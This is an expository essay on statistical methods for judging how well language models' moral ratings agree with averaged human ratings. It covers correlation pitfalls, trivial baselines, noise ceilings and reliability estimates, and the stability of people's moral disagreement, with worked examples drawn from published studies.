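# Noise ceilings and trivial baselines for language models' agreement with human moral judgements

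## What a high correlation between model and human moral ratings reports

Researchers in psychology and computer science compare large language models' ratings of how right or wrong an action is with people's ratings. They usually give both the same short scenarios, average the people's ratings of each one, and correlate those averages with the model's ratings. They have found correlations above .9 more than once. Some researchers care about these correlations because models now give moral advice and act on people's behalf. Others care because a model that answers as people do might serve as a *simulated participant*, whose answers replace a person's in a psychological study. Interpreting a correlation is harder than computing it, and starts with examining the scenarios and ratings used.

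*Can AI language models replace human participants?*, a 2023 paper by Dillion, Tandon and colleagues, reported a result that drew press coverage and later criticism. They collected moral scenarios from five published papers, including yelling at a server, stealing a parking space and saving someone from an oncoming car. They showed OpenAI's GPT-3.5 16 scenarios as examples, then had it rate the remaining 464 on a scale from very immoral to very moral. Its ratings correlated .95 with the average human ratings. For one of the five sources, they could also split the human raters by gender and age, and the correlation stayed above .93 in every group. GPT-3.5 did better than Delphi, a language model that specialises in moral judgement. For older models, the article cites .79, on ratings that only distinguished immoral from not immoral.

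All 16 examples came from a corpus that Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues compiled for research on how people form impressions of one another (*Impression formation stimuli*, 2022). Examples like these help a model match human ratings, since they can show it which end of the scale is which and roughly what sort of act is rated −3.

Another worry is leakage, meaning that a model's training text may have included the test scenarios or even the average human ratings. This is a concrete risk here because Mickelberg and colleagues print their 160 statements in a table with the mean ratings. Dillion and colleagues say they ran leakage checks to make sure GPT-3.5 had not just memorised the scenarios, but their article gives no figures from those checks and refers readers to a companion website.

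Despite a correlation of .95, GPT-3.5 differed oddly from people on some scenarios. People condemned coaches who rooted for the opposing team, but GPT-3.5 did not, and it judged killing enemies in war more harshly than people did. Dillion and colleagues suggest that models err where intuitions compete, such as loyalty against sportsmanship, or direct harm against the protection of one's comrades. They call the correlation "just one anecdote" and offer the deflationary explanation that moral judgements depend heavily on a few structural features of a scenario (someone acts intentionally, someone causes damage, someone vulnerable suffers), which a language model may easily detect. They add that any one model can act as only a single participant, because models tend to collapse the variety of human opinion into one typical answer. They expect models to supplement human participants but never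 fully replace them.

Axios' *Social scientists look to AI models to study human behavior* (2023) reported that a language model's responses "correlated 95%" with human ones. A correlation of .95 means that a linear prediction from the model's ratings accounts for about 90 percent (.95 squared) of the variation in the average human ratings. The correlation itself is not a percentage, though it is easy to misread as agreement on 95 scenarios out of 100, and it doesn't show whether the model gave any scenario the same rating as people did.

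Tests of language models' moral competence usually score the models against a reference answer. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveys 69 such papers from 2020 to 2025. All but one look at the models' verdicts on cases, and 52 of the 69 (75 percent) compare the models' judgements with a reference standard. The formats range from a right-or-wrong choice to rating scales, and the standards range from crowdworkers' annotations to expert opinion, so correlation with average ratings is only one of several such comparisons. Only ten papers consider whether a verdict is reasonable regardless of whether it matches a particular reference answer. Snoswell and colleagues think scoring against a reference answer is a mistake. They argue that reasonable people disagree on most moral problems above a certain complexity, so turning a crowd's judgements into one correct answer requires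 a method of aggregation. Different methods give different results, and they see no principled way to choose among them. Averaging is one such method, so its effect on the data is worth examining even if one doesn't accept their whole argument.

### From a table of ratings to one average per scenario

A correlation of this kind is based on a table of individual ratings. Each row is an *item*, one scenario or action, and each column is a *rater*, one person who judges items.

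The corpus of Mickelberg and colleagues, for example, contains 160 statements about a "Person X". 400 Americans recruited online through Prolific rated how morally bad or good each behaviour was, from −4 to +4, along with three other qualities such as competence. Pre-testing had suggested that people tire after about 40 statements, so each rater saw only 40, selected at random in a way that gave every statement 100 ratings. The corpus therefore has 16,000 moral ratings out of a possible 64,000 (own arithmetic).

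The correlation with a model never touches those cells directly. Researchers first collapse each row into a *mean rating*, the average of all raters' scores for that item. Quite a lot disappears in this step. One rater is severe about everything, another has a soft spot for animals, a third misread the sentence, and in a large enough group most of this cancels out. The size of the effect follows from a standard formula. If individual ratings of an item scatter around their average with a standard deviation of s, then the average of k independent raters has a standard error of

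s / √k

which is the typical distance between that average and the one an unlimited supply of similar raters would give. With 100 raters the scatter shrinks to a tenth. The formula has no way of telling a slip of the finger from a considered moral disagreement, and averaging shrinks both alike.

A small data set shows all this on real numbers. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, picked 30 of Dillion's scenarios, put them into a common "Person X" format and collected fresh ratings from 374 people in the United States. Each person rated either these 30 items or altered versions of them, which belonged to an experiment on rewording. If the random split was even, about 187 people rated each original item. The scale ran from −4, extremely unethical, to +4, extremely ethical. The models got the same instructions as the people,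 plus some example scenarios with ratings, and answered every query ten times. For one of the models, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, the paper prints the mean and standard deviation of every item next to the human values. Five of the 30 look like this:

| Scenario, shortened | Human mean | Human SD | GPT-4o-mini mean | GPT-4o-mini SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housed five nieces and nephews for a year because a sister was very unwell | 3.40 | 1.17 | 3.89 | 0.04 |
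| Let another person have his coat in cold weather | 3.09 | 1.21 | 3.04 | 2.47 |
| Worked on a campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 | 2.19 | 3.86 | 0.11 |
| Executed a squad of surrendering enemy troops | −2.49 | 2.37 | −4.00 | 0.00 |
| Left their children alone in the car for two hours on a hot day to have a drink | −3.35 | 1.57 | −3.90 | 0.04 |

The human SD column measures how much ratings vary across people, while the model SD column measures how much they vary when the same model is asked the same question ten times, which is closer to asking one person ten times.

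The average human rating for executing the surrendering troops is −2.49, clearly on the unethical side, but the standard deviation of 2.37 is too large for every rating to have been on that side. If all raters had stayed between −4 and 0, that average would allow a standard deviation of at most about 1.94 (own arithmetic). So at least a few people rated the execution as ethical or clicked the wrong end of the scale. The mean doesn't show these ratings, and with 187 raters its standard error is only about 0.17 (own arithmetic).

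GPT-4o-mini's average rating for the coat item hides a standard deviation of 2.47 over ten answers, which is bizarre for a model whose answers otherwise hardly vary. Nine answers near +3.8 and a single −4 would fit both the printed mean and the standard deviation (my calculation; the paper does not comment on the item). If so, the model once rated giving a freezing person a coat as extremely unethical, perhaps because it mixed up the direction of the scale, and that answer brought its average almost exactly to the human value.

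Moral ratings averaged over a hundred or more people come out nearly the same when other people do the rating, even for items on which individuals disagree widely. In this sense, there is a "human judgement" for a model to match. Four of the 30 items appear word for word in the earlier corpus of Mickelberg and colleagues, where different people answered a slightly different question. The children in the car got −3.56 there and −3.35 here. A babysitter who shook a baby until it suffered brain damage got −3.55 and −3.49, a false rumour about a colleague −3.09 and −3.14, and closing the elevator door on an elderly neighbour −2.08 and −2.36. No pair differs by more than 0.28.

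Over the 30 items, Schröder and colleagues report a correlation with the human means of .99 for GPT-4o-mini and .97 for GPT-3.5. Llama-3.1 70b, an open model, also reached .99, as did CENTAUR, a version of it that other researchers had trained further on about ten million human responses from psychology experiments. Schröder and colleagues present their GPT-3.5 as the model Dillion and colleagues used, but they name GPT-3.5-Turbo and Dillion and colleagues name text-davinci-003, so this is probably not an exact repetition. text-davinci-003 dates from 2022 and GPT-4o-mini from 2024, and several generations have followed, so their scores are poor evidence about what current systems can do. The scores are still suitable for working out what a correlation this high means, because the arithmetic is the same for any model.

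### Pearson's r

The correlation in these studies is Pearson's r. In words: for each item, take how far the human mean lies above or below the average of all human means, and how far the model's rating lies above or below the model's own average. Multiply the two distances and add up the products over all items. Then divide by a quantity that reflects how widely each set of numbers is spread, which forces the result to lie between −1 and 1. With xᵢ for the human mean of item i, yᵢ for the model's rating, and x̄ and ȳ for the averages over all items:

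r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[ Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² ]

An r of 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, and an r of 0 means a straight line doesn't help predict one set of ratings from the other.

The five rows above illustrate the calculation (all arithmetic here is this report's own). The human means average 0.65 and the model's ratings average 0.58. The item about the nieces and nephews is 2.75 above the human average and 3.31 above the model's, which gives a product of 9.11. The item about the children in the car is 4.00 below the human average and 4.48 below the model's, and these two negative distances give a positive product of 17.91. The five products sum to 53.80, and dividing by the denominator of 54.51 gives an r of .987. The same calculation on all 30 items gives .991, consistent with the published .99.

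Consider now what the formula throws away. Only distances from an average enter it, so adding a constant to every model rating changes nothing. Multiplying every model rating by a positive number b changes nothing either, because b appears once above the fraction line and once below it and cancels:

r(x, a + b·y) = r(x, y) for any a and any b > 0

Suppose a second model halved each of GPT-4o-mini's ratings and then added 2. It would rate the execution of surrendering troops at 0, neither ethical nor unethical. The children in the hot car would get 0.05, barely on the ethical side, and housing the nieces and nephews would get 3.95. The second model's ratings would still have a correlation of .99 with the human means, but no one would say that it shares people's moral judgements, since it rates nothing as unethical.

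The other property, which is less obvious but matters more for reading published figures, is that r depends on which items the researchers chose, especially how far apart they lie. If we remove the two bad acts from the table and keep the three good ones, r drops from .987 to −.10. People rated the nieces and nephews highest, then the coat, then the prisoners, while GPT-4o-mini rated the prisoners almost as high as the nieces and nephews and the coat well below both. Three items are too few to prove anything about a model, but the drop here comes entirely from narrowing the range of items, since the ratings are the same in both calculations.

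One can write this down more generally. Fit the best straight line for predicting the human means from the model's ratings, and call the variance of the leftover errors E. If V is the variance of the human means across items, then

r² = 1 − E / V

For the 30 items, the human means have a standard deviation of 2.89 scale points and the errors have one of 0.39 (own arithmetic, as are the next figures). This gives the correlation of .99. If the items were closer together and the errors stayed the same, r would be .92 with a standard deviation of 1 between the human means, and .63 with one of 0.5. The model would be no worse at predicting human ratings, because its errors would be the same size. A test that includes both child neglect and acts of rescue will therefore produce high correlations more easily than one that covers only slightly different degrees of rudeness.

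The 30 items are an extreme case of such spread. People rated 16 of them as good, with means from 2.40 to 3.40, and 14 as bad, with means from −3.49 to −1.96 (whipping a pony that had broken loose from its pen). No item has a mean between −1.96 and 2.40. By contrast, Mickelberg and colleagues wrote 64 of their 160 statements to be morally neutral, such as one about a person who buys a loaf of bread every day because they love the smell.

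### What to set beside the number

With items in two clumps like that, a predictor that could only tell good acts from bad ones might score very well. One could test this by building that predictor and scoring it on the same items. A *trivial baseline* is a predictor with little or no moral knowledge, and its score shows how high a correlation is possible with so little knowledge. Dillion and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 with Delphi, but Delphi is a full language model for moral judgement, so GPT-3.5's higher score does not show how much of the .95 correlation a trivial baseline could have reached.

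A second comparison is between the model and individual people. The human ratings in these correlations are averages over many people, so someone with an unusual view, such as that executing prisoners of war is sometimes defensible, will not correlate perfectly with them. The *leave-one-out score* measures how well one rater's answers match the average of the other raters. A model at .95 would be an unusually poor match if people typically scored .99, but would match the average better than nearly everyone if they typically scored .80. The latter would be impressive in one respect, but a little suspicious if the model is meant to stand in for individual people. Calculating people's typical score requires each person's ratings, or at least the standard deviations and some assumptions, so a table of means is not enough.

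The *noise ceiling* is the highest correlation with human mean ratings that a perfect predictor, one that knew the exact average opinion of the whole population, could be expected to reach. It is below 1 because the human means come from finite samples and so contain some error, which a model cannot predict. With 187 raters per item and acts as different as rescue and neglect, the ceiling should be very near 1. With five raters per item, or with items that differ only slightly, it can be a good deal lower, and a model's correlation of .85 might then be as good a result as the data permit.

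## The noise ceiling: the highest correlation that unreliable ratings allow

A short derivation shows how the noise ceiling depends on the scatter of people's ratings, the number of raters and the spread of the items. It starts by splitting every rating into two parts:

xᵢⱼ = tᵢ + eᵢⱼ

The rating that person j gives item i is the item's value tᵢ plus an error eᵢⱼ, where tᵢ is the average rating the item would get if the whole population rated it and eᵢⱼ is the difference between this person's rating and that average. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (Wan, Lin and Kreiss, 2026) uses this model for ratings of how strongly a phrase such as "a chiseled jawline" suggests a woman, a man or a non-binary person. The model isn't specific to gender and suits moral ratings just as well. The word "error" is slightly unfair because it covers considered moral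 disagreement as well as accidental slips, and whether the two should be grouped together is a separate dispute.

The derivation also requires the errors to average zero for each item and to be independent of one another. If all raters misread a badly worded scenario in the same way, their shared mistake becomes part of the item value, and no calculation on the ratings can reveal it.

### From one rating to the ceiling

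Write T for the variance of the item values and s² for the variance of the errors. *Single-rater reliability* is the share of the variance in one person's ratings that comes from the items:

R₁ = T / (T + s²)

This is also the correlation to expect between two randomly chosen raters, since the item values are all that their ratings have in common.

Averaging over k raters leaves the item values alone and divides the error variance by k. The *reliability of the mean* is therefore

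Rₖ = T / (T + s²/k) = k·R₁ / (1 + (k − 1)·R₁)

The second form contains only the single-rater reliability and the number of raters. It is the Spearman–Brown formula, which the psychologists Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910.

Averaging over several raters can raise reliability a lot. Kolling, Moussa and colleagues (2026), in *SCRIBE*, had 921 people judge how strongly various properties apply to various concepts, and compared the average ratings with scores from a group of language models. A single rater's reliability, R₁, was only .40 when people saw the concept alone, and .27 and .24 when they saw it in a sentence written to weaken or strengthen the association. Averaging eight raters raised these figures to .84, .74 and .72. The formula gives nearly the same results. For the concept alone, 8 × .40 divided by 1 + 7 × .40 is .84 (own arithmetic).

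Now take a perfect predictor, one that knows every tᵢ, and correlate it with the human means. The two share a covariance of T, because the errors are unrelated to the item values. The predictor's standard deviation is √T and that of the means is √(T + s²/k), so

noise ceiling = T / [√T · √(T + s²/k)] = √Rₖ

For the three conditions in *SCRIBE* this comes to .92, .86 and .85.

People often forget to take the square root, perhaps because it seems odd that a predictor can correlate .92 with ratings whose reliability is only .84. Reliability is the correlation between two noisy sets of ratings. If eight new people rated the same concepts, their averages would correlate .84 with the old ones because both sets contain error. A perfect predictor has no error, so its correlation with the ratings is multiplied by √.84 once instead of twice.

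Most predictors aren't perfect, and the same reasoning covers them. If a model correlates r(true) with the item values, then its expected correlation with the human means is r(true) times √Rₖ. When the model's own scores are noisy too, their reliability enters in the same way:

r(observed) = r(true) · √(R(model) · R(human))

Spearman published this rule in 1904, in *The Proof and Measurement of Association between Two Things*. Psychologists call the reduction in correlation caused by noise *attenuation*. The *correction for attenuation* divides the observed correlation by the square root to estimate what the correlation would be without noise.

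The rule also helps to check whether noise could explain a weak correlation. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) compares how irrelevant text in a prompt changes different models' answers, and finds that the questions it affects in one model are almost uncorrelated with those it affects in another. On one of the paper's benchmarks the attenuation factor is at least .75, so noise alone can't have hidden a true correlation of .30, which would still have appeared as .22 or more.

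Whether to correct for the model's noise depends on the question. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) studies networks that predict how authentic an image looks to people. It lowers the ceiling to account for noise in both the human ratings and the model, and uses the average correlation between ten variants of a network as the model's reliability. That makes sense for finding out what this kind of network can learn. Someone who plans to use one particular network's scores should correct only for noise in the human ratings, because the network's noise will still affect those scores.

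### Four ways to estimate it

Nobody observes T and s² directly, so researchers have to estimate the reliability from ratings or from published summaries of them.

To use *split halves*, researchers randomly divide each item's raters into two groups, average each group's ratings, and correlate the two sets of averages across items. They repeat this with many random divisions and take the mean correlation, r. Because each half has only half the raters, they apply the Spearman–Brown formula for a doubling, 2r / (1 + r), and then take the square root of the result. The method requires every individual rating, and the two halves must be random samples of the same pool of people. It also works for quantities other than averages. For example, *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) uses 1,000 such splits for rankings of survey questions, but warns that both formulas are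 only approximate for rank correlations.

The *intraclass correlation*, or ICC, estimates the same reliabilities by separating the variance between items from the variance among raters of the same item. ICC(1,1) estimates R₁ and ICC(1,k) estimates Rₖ, so the ceiling is the square root of ICC(1,k). These one-way ICCs count a rater's general severity as error. That is right when different people rate different items, as in the corpus of Mickelberg and colleagues, because an item may happen to get a severe group. When everybody rates every item, one person's severity moves all the means by the same amount, which doesn't affect a correlation. The one-way ICC then makes the ceiling slightly too low, and a two-way ICC, which removes differences in severity, is the better choice.

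*The Grounding Gap* (2026), a comparison of how people and language models understand abstract concepts, estimates the reliability of the same ratings with both split halves and an ICC, using about 30 raters per concept. The two estimates are .909 and .916 for 236 abstract words, and .968 and .969 for 119 concrete ones. At least with that many raters, the choice of method hardly matters.

Often a paper prints only a mean and a standard deviation for each item. Nowicki, Marciniak and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Affect Analysis*, had this problem with a well-known set of emotional photographs, each rated by 60 people, and used the *variance formula*:

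Rₖ = (V − s²/k) / V

V is the variance of the published means across items, and s² is the average of the squared standard deviations. Noise in the means makes V too large by s²/k, so the formula subtracts that amount. This is another form of ICC(1,k), so it treats severity the same way. Calculating it requires the number of raters as well as the standard deviations. Nowicki and colleagues gave no ceiling for another set of photographs because their copy of its ratings contained only means.

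Predicting each rater's judgements from the group's, first without that rater and then with them, gives a lower and an upper bound on the noise ceiling instead of one estimate. Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*, showed groups of ten people pairs of sentences and asked which sentence they were more likely to encounter. For the lower bound, they predicted each person's choices from the majority of the other nine. For the upper bound, they included the person in the majority, which inflates the prediction's accuracy because the choice being predicted counts towards the majority.

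The same can be done with ratings, by correlating each person with the average of the others and then with the average of everyone. For eight raters with an R₁ of .40, the bounds should be near .57 and .69 (own arithmetic). The ceiling between them is .63 (√R₁) rather than the .92 above, because these bounds limit how well a predictor can match *individual* raters. They suit a study that scores a model against one person at a time and averages the results, but are much too low for one that correlates a model with the mean rating.

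### Figures that are mistaken for the ceiling

One set of ratings therefore produces several correlations between people, all of which somebody could describe as "human agreement". With eight raters and an R₁ of .40, as for the concepts that Kolling and colleagues showed without a sentence, the model of item value plus error predicts these values (own arithmetic):

| Figure | What it correlates | Expected value |
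|---|---|---|
| Pairwise correlation | One rater with one other rater | .40 |
| Leave-one-out score | One rater with the average of the other seven | .57 |
| Uncorrected split-half | The average of four raters with the average of the other four | .73 |
| Reliability of the mean | The average of eight raters with the average of eight new ones | .84 |
| Noise ceiling | The average of eight raters with the item values | .92 |

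Only the last row limits a model's correlation with the mean ratings. The language models in *SCRIBE* had a correlation of .73 in this condition, which Kolling and colleagues correctly report as about 80 percent of the ceiling. If they had used the uncorrected split-half correlation as the ceiling, the models would have appeared to reach it, and with the pairwise correlation they would have appeared to score over 180 percent.

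In practice, a model can exceed the uncorrected correlation between two halves of the human sample. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* ranks questions by how much people's answers differ by ideology. Rankings from two random halves of the respondents correlated only .35, while one fine-tuned model's ranking correlated .47 with the ranking from one half. The paper attributes this to the model's predictions having no sampling noise of their own. A perfect predictor would be expected to correlate about √.35, or .59, with a half-sample's ranking (own arithmetic), so the model was still well below the noise ceiling.

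The mistake appears even in otherwise careful work. Nowicki and colleagues treat the correlation between two halves of the raters as the limit for any model, and they even convert their variance estimate, which was already on the right scale, back to the scale of half-samples. For ratings of how arousing an AI-generated image is, the halves correlated .69. The model that did best overall scored .39, which they count as 56 percent of the ceiling. If .69 is the uncorrected figure, as their description implies, the reliability of all the raters together is .82, the ceiling is .90, and the model reached only 43 percent of it (own arithmetic). The correction strengthens their conclusion that models are poor at judging arousal. For disgust, where the halves correlated .98, it makes almost no difference.

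*The Grounding Gap* presents its reliability of .909 as a ceiling without taking the square root, which would give .95. Wan and colleagues give the right formula, but a sentence near it gives the ICC as the upper bound without taking its square root. They also call the leave-one-out score a ceiling, though many of the models they tested scored around or above it. Models can exceed this score because it describes a typical person, which makes it suited to comparing models with individual people.

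All these substitutes are too low, so they all flatter the model.

### The ceiling for the 30 scenarios

Schröder and colleagues do not need to have published individual ratings for their 30 scenarios to have a ceiling, because the means and standard deviations are enough for the variance formula. The human means have a variance of about 8.3, and the squared standard deviations average about 2.6. With about 187 raters per item, the error variance of a mean is 2.6 / 187, or 0.014. This gives (all figures for the 30 scenarios here are own arithmetic):

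Rₖ = (8.3 − 0.014) / 8.3 = .998, and a noise ceiling of √.998 = .999

Only large errors in the inputs would change this. If people disagreed about every item as much as they did about executing surrendering troops, where the standard deviation was 2.37, the ceiling would still be .998. Each person rated all the items in their version, so counting differences in how harshly people rate overall as error makes the estimated ceiling too low, if anything.

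Four items also appear in the corpus of Mickelberg and colleagues, which allows a rough check of the formula. If the two sets of means differed only because of sampling error, they would typically differ by about 0.20 scale points. Their root-mean-square difference is 0.18. Four items are limited evidence, but they suggest that the error is about as small as the formula implies.

Correcting GPT-4o-mini's correlation of .991 for noise in the human ratings raises it only to .992. Noise accounts for about 9 percent of the variance in the human means that the model's ratings leave unexplained. The model's typical error of 0.39 scale points would shrink only to 0.37 if every American had rated the scenarios. For GPT-3.5, whose correlation is .97, noise accounts for about 3 percent of the unexplained variance. The rest is a real difference between the models and the people, apart from some randomness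 in the models' answers. That randomness can even increase agreement, as it seems to have done on the coat item.

The ceiling is so high partly because there were 187 raters and partly because the items' average ratings are so far apart. Even a single rater would have a reliability of .76, and the average of five raters would allow a correlation of .97. A perfect predictor would be limited to .95, the figure that Dillion and colleagues reported for GPT-3.5 on their larger set, only if each scenario's average came from about three people. The ratings of their scenarios may be closer together, so this calculation doesn't estimate their ceiling. But with many raters and a mixture of kind and cruel acts, noise in the ratings explains almost none of a model's shortfall from a perfect correlation.

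Published noise ceilings for moral ratings seem to be scarce, even though they take only a few minutes to calculate. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) reports a ceiling for dilemmas about which online content to remove, but it applies to how long people took to decide rather than to their decisions. The paper calculates this ceiling as the square root of a corrected split-half reliability and gives an interval around it.

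### When raters are few and items alike

Safety ratings of street photographs from Huddersfield are an example of the opposite case. Parkinson, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing*, asked people to imagine standing in each place and rate how safe they would feel, from 1 to 5. They collected 3,669 ratings of 494 images, an average of 7.4 per image but a median of only 5. Their system's predictions had a correlation of .262 with the mean ratings.

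Ratings from two random halves of the raters correlated at .356. From this, the Spearman–Brown formula estimates a reliability of .525 for the full set of ratings. Parkinson and colleagues give the ceiling as .737, although the square root of .525 is .725 (my calculation). With either ceiling, even a perfect predictor of local opinion would have a correlation far below 1 with the ratings. The system's corrected correlation is about .36.

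Most of the difference arises because the streets' average ratings are much closer together than those of the moral scenarios. A single safety rating has a reliability of only about .13, which implies that the streets' true averages have a standard deviation of about 0.4 points (own arithmetic). Disagreement among raters explains little of the difference, because it is only slightly greater for streets. Ratings of the same image typically had a standard deviation of 1.0 on a scale four points long, or a quarter of its length. For the 30 moral scenarios, the figure is about 1.6 on a scale eight points long, or a fifth.

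More raters would raise the ceiling considerably. Parkinson and colleagues calculate a ceiling of .78 for ten ratings per image and .87 for twenty. A moral study with few raters and similar items could face much the same limit.

A low ceiling can also be wrongly blamed for low scores. Parkinson and colleagues tried a second system, which had done 44 percent better on their benchmark, and it scored .250 on the same photographs. They suggest that two such different systems would score alike if something outside the systems limited both scores. The noise ceiling can't be that limit, because both scores are little more than a third of it, and a better system could have scored much higher.

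### Dividing by the ceiling

Many studies report a model's correlation as a percentage of the ceiling. Unlike raw correlations, these percentages can be compared between studies with different numbers of raters. Parkinson and colleagues recommend them for that reason, but note that the correction raises their own headline figure, so they also report the raw correlation, the ceiling and the method. Readers need all of these because a high percentage can come from a good model or from a poor estimate of the ceiling. A score of 100 percent means that the model does as well as a predictor without any noise. Individual raters are all noisy, so it is wrong to describe this score as "as good as a human", as people sometimes do.

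The ceiling is itself an estimate, and its uncertainty matters more when the ceiling is low. For the ideology ranking above, the correlation of .35 between halves comes from only 21 questions, so its standard error is roughly .2. If the correlation is one standard error lower, the ceiling against a half-sample is .39, and the model's .47 is 120 percent of it. If it is one standard error higher, the ceiling is .74, and the model's .47 is 64 percent of it (own arithmetic). A reported result of "79 percent" therefore means very little without an interval. Kolling and colleagues report a 95 percent interval of 75 to 85 for their 80 percent.

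Repeating the random split thousands of times only averages out the effect of which raters landed in which half. It does not remove this uncertainty, because every split uses the same items and raters, and a different sample of either could have produced a different ceiling. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* resamples the items for its ceilings, which captures more of the uncertainty.

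Scores can therefore exceed 100 percent even when nothing has gone wrong. The ceiling is an expected value, and in a finite set of items the errors will sometimes favour the model by chance, as Wan and colleagues note. But if a score is far above 100 percent, the most likely cause is one of the wrong figures from the table.

Leakage is a more worrying cause of scores above the ceiling. The derivation assumes that errors in the human ratings are unrelated to the model's predictions. This assumption fails if the model has seen the averages it is supposed to predict. A model that had memorised Mickelberg and colleagues' printed means would reproduce the sampling errors in them along with the true item values, so it would correlate 1.00 with those means whatever the ceiling. When the ceiling is low, a score well above it could reveal the leak. The ceiling for the 30 scenarios is .999, which is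 too close to 1 for a score to reveal a leak in this way.

A ceiling applies only to the items it was calculated on. The 16 good acts among the 30 scenarios have mean ratings between 2.40 and 3.40. Suppose these means have a standard deviation of 0.3, which would be typical of such a range, and that raters disagree about the good acts as much as they do about the scenarios on average. The ceiling for the good acts alone would then be about .92 with the same 187 raters and about .61 with 20, whereas 20 raters would give a ceiling of .99 for all 30 scenarios (own arithmetic). So it would be wrong to compare a correlation among the good acts with the .999 ceiling for all 30 scenarios.

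The ceiling also depends on who the raters are. Parkinson and colleagues write of their walkers that splitting one group of participants shows only how well a predictor could agree with people like them, not with "some idealised universal perceiver". The raters of the 30 scenarios all lived in the United States. A model that perfectly predicted the average moral opinions of people in Indonesia might still fall far below the American ceiling.

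## When people disagree: the limits of treating disagreement as noise

Two scenarios can have the same mean rating of 0 on the scale from −4 to +4 even if people agree about one and disagree about the other. Suppose everybody finds the first scenario neutral and rates it 0, while half of people rate the second −4 and the other half rate it +4. A model that rates both scenarios 0 matches both means exactly, but it agrees with nobody about the second.

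The formula for the noise ceiling counts every deviation from an item's mean as error. By that standard, ratings of the second scenario are as unreliable as this scale allows, with an error variance of 16, even if every rater is certain and could defend their view at length. Items on which people give widely different judgements are *contested items*. The objection to the ceiling is that it treats firm moral disagreement about these items as if people had misread the question.

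The ceiling is still correct as a limit on predicting means. If 100 people rate the second scenario, their mean has a standard error of 0.4, because a sample can easily contain 55 people from one camp and 45 from the other, and no model can predict whom the researchers will recruit. But a model that reaches the ceiling has captured only the means, and what it missed may include the moral views of half the population as well as noise.

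### Asking the same people twice

Ratings collected once can't show whether a disagreement is firm, since the people who chose +4 this week might choose −4 next week. To find out, researchers have to ask the same people again. The error in the earlier model of a rating then splits into two parts:

xᵢⱼ = tᵢ + dᵢⱼ + wᵢⱼ

Here dᵢⱼ is person j's lasting departure from the average for item i, and wᵢⱼ is whatever changes from one occasion to the next. Write D and W for their variances, which add up to the old error variance s². If we correlate people's first ratings of one item with their second ratings of it, only the lasting part is common to both:

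retest correlation = D / (D + W)

So the retest correlation, without squaring, is the share of the disagreement that is stable. For the divided scenario, it would be 1 if everybody repeated their rating and about 0 if everybody picked an end of the scale at random each time. A single round of ratings would look the same in both cases.

In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave 288 people, nearly all of them British, six dilemmas in which an action would kill one person and save five. People rated on a seven-point scale whether the agent should do it, then rated the same dilemmas again six to eight days later, with the characters renamed to make the dilemmas harder to recognise. The retest correlations ran from .55 to .74 and averaged .66, so about two thirds of the disagreement was stable over a week. Part of that stability may come from people who remembered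 their first answer, or who favour one end of a scale whatever the question.

The remaining third includes some large swings. On average, 14 percent of people crossed the midpoint of the scale between the two weeks, from "should" to "should not" or back, and they typically moved by more than half its length. Slightly over half of the participants crossed it on at least one of the six dilemmas. Reversals were rarest on a dilemma labelled Transplant, at 8 percent, yet its retest correlation of .61 was below average, probably because most people rated it alike, which leaves little stable disagreement for a correlation to detect. Since a low reversal rate can go with a low retest correlation, it helps to have both measures.

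People might have reversed their ratings for good reasons, after thinking the dilemma over. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong tested this by bringing 241 participants back for a third round. Those who had reversed a rating once were more likely to reverse one again, which suggests they had not reached a considered conclusion. Only 16 percent said that thought or discussion had changed their mind about any of the dilemmas, and these people accounted for about a fifth of the reversals.

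In *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, Rehren found that judgements about killing one to save five were about as stable as responses to the statements in two moral questionnaires, even though such dilemmas are meant to be hard. Over longer periods, lasting changes of mind matter more. *When Friends' and Society's Expectations Collide* followed students through four years of college and found correlations between their first and last years of .52 for what they felt obliged to do and .53 for what they decided to do. These correlations are already corrected for measurement error, so week-to-week wavering can't explain why they are so far below 1.

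### Twenty answers from each person

Asking people the same questions only twice reveals little about any one person, who may have wavered just that once. For *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) questioned people in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In each session, participants saw 60 pairs of patients and chose which patient in each pair should get the only available kidney. Six of these choices were repeated in every session, with the patients switched from left to right and their characteristics in a new order. In the larger of two studies, 52 people saw each repeated choice twice per session, so each person answered it up to 20 times.

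Three of the repeated choices were easy. At least 99 percent of all answers favoured the same patient, and people almost never contradicted themselves. The other three were contested:

| How answers split between the two patients | Answers that match the person's own usual choice | Two answers from one person differ (own arithmetic) | Two answers from different people differ (own arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
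| 63% to 37% | 85.8% | 21% | 47% |
| 53% to 47% | 86.4% | 20% | 50% |
| 72% to 28% | 87.9% | 18% | 40% |

The second column is what Boerstler and colleagues call stability. A person who picks patient A nine times out of ten is 90 percent stable, but two of their answers will differ 18 percent of the time, so stability is not the chance that someone gives the same answer twice. The third column gives the chance that two answers from the same person differ, calculated from the mean and standard deviation of people's stability.

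Dividing the third column by the fourth shows that wavering makes up 41 to 46 percent of the disagreement. The other 54 to 59 percent comes from stable differences between people (own arithmetic). This stable share is a little smaller than for the dilemmas about killing one to save five, although a choice between two patients and a rating on a scale aren't strictly comparable. On both kinds of item, treating all disagreement as noise would discard mostly stable differences of opinion.

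Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the wavering. People took longer over answers that went against their usual choice, and they wavered most when, judging by their other choices, they saw the two patients' claims as nearly equal. Boerstler and colleagues point out that someone indifferent between two patients may pick a different one each day without ever changing their view. On a scale with a neutral midpoint, that person would choose the midpoint every time, but having to name a patient makes their view look unstable.

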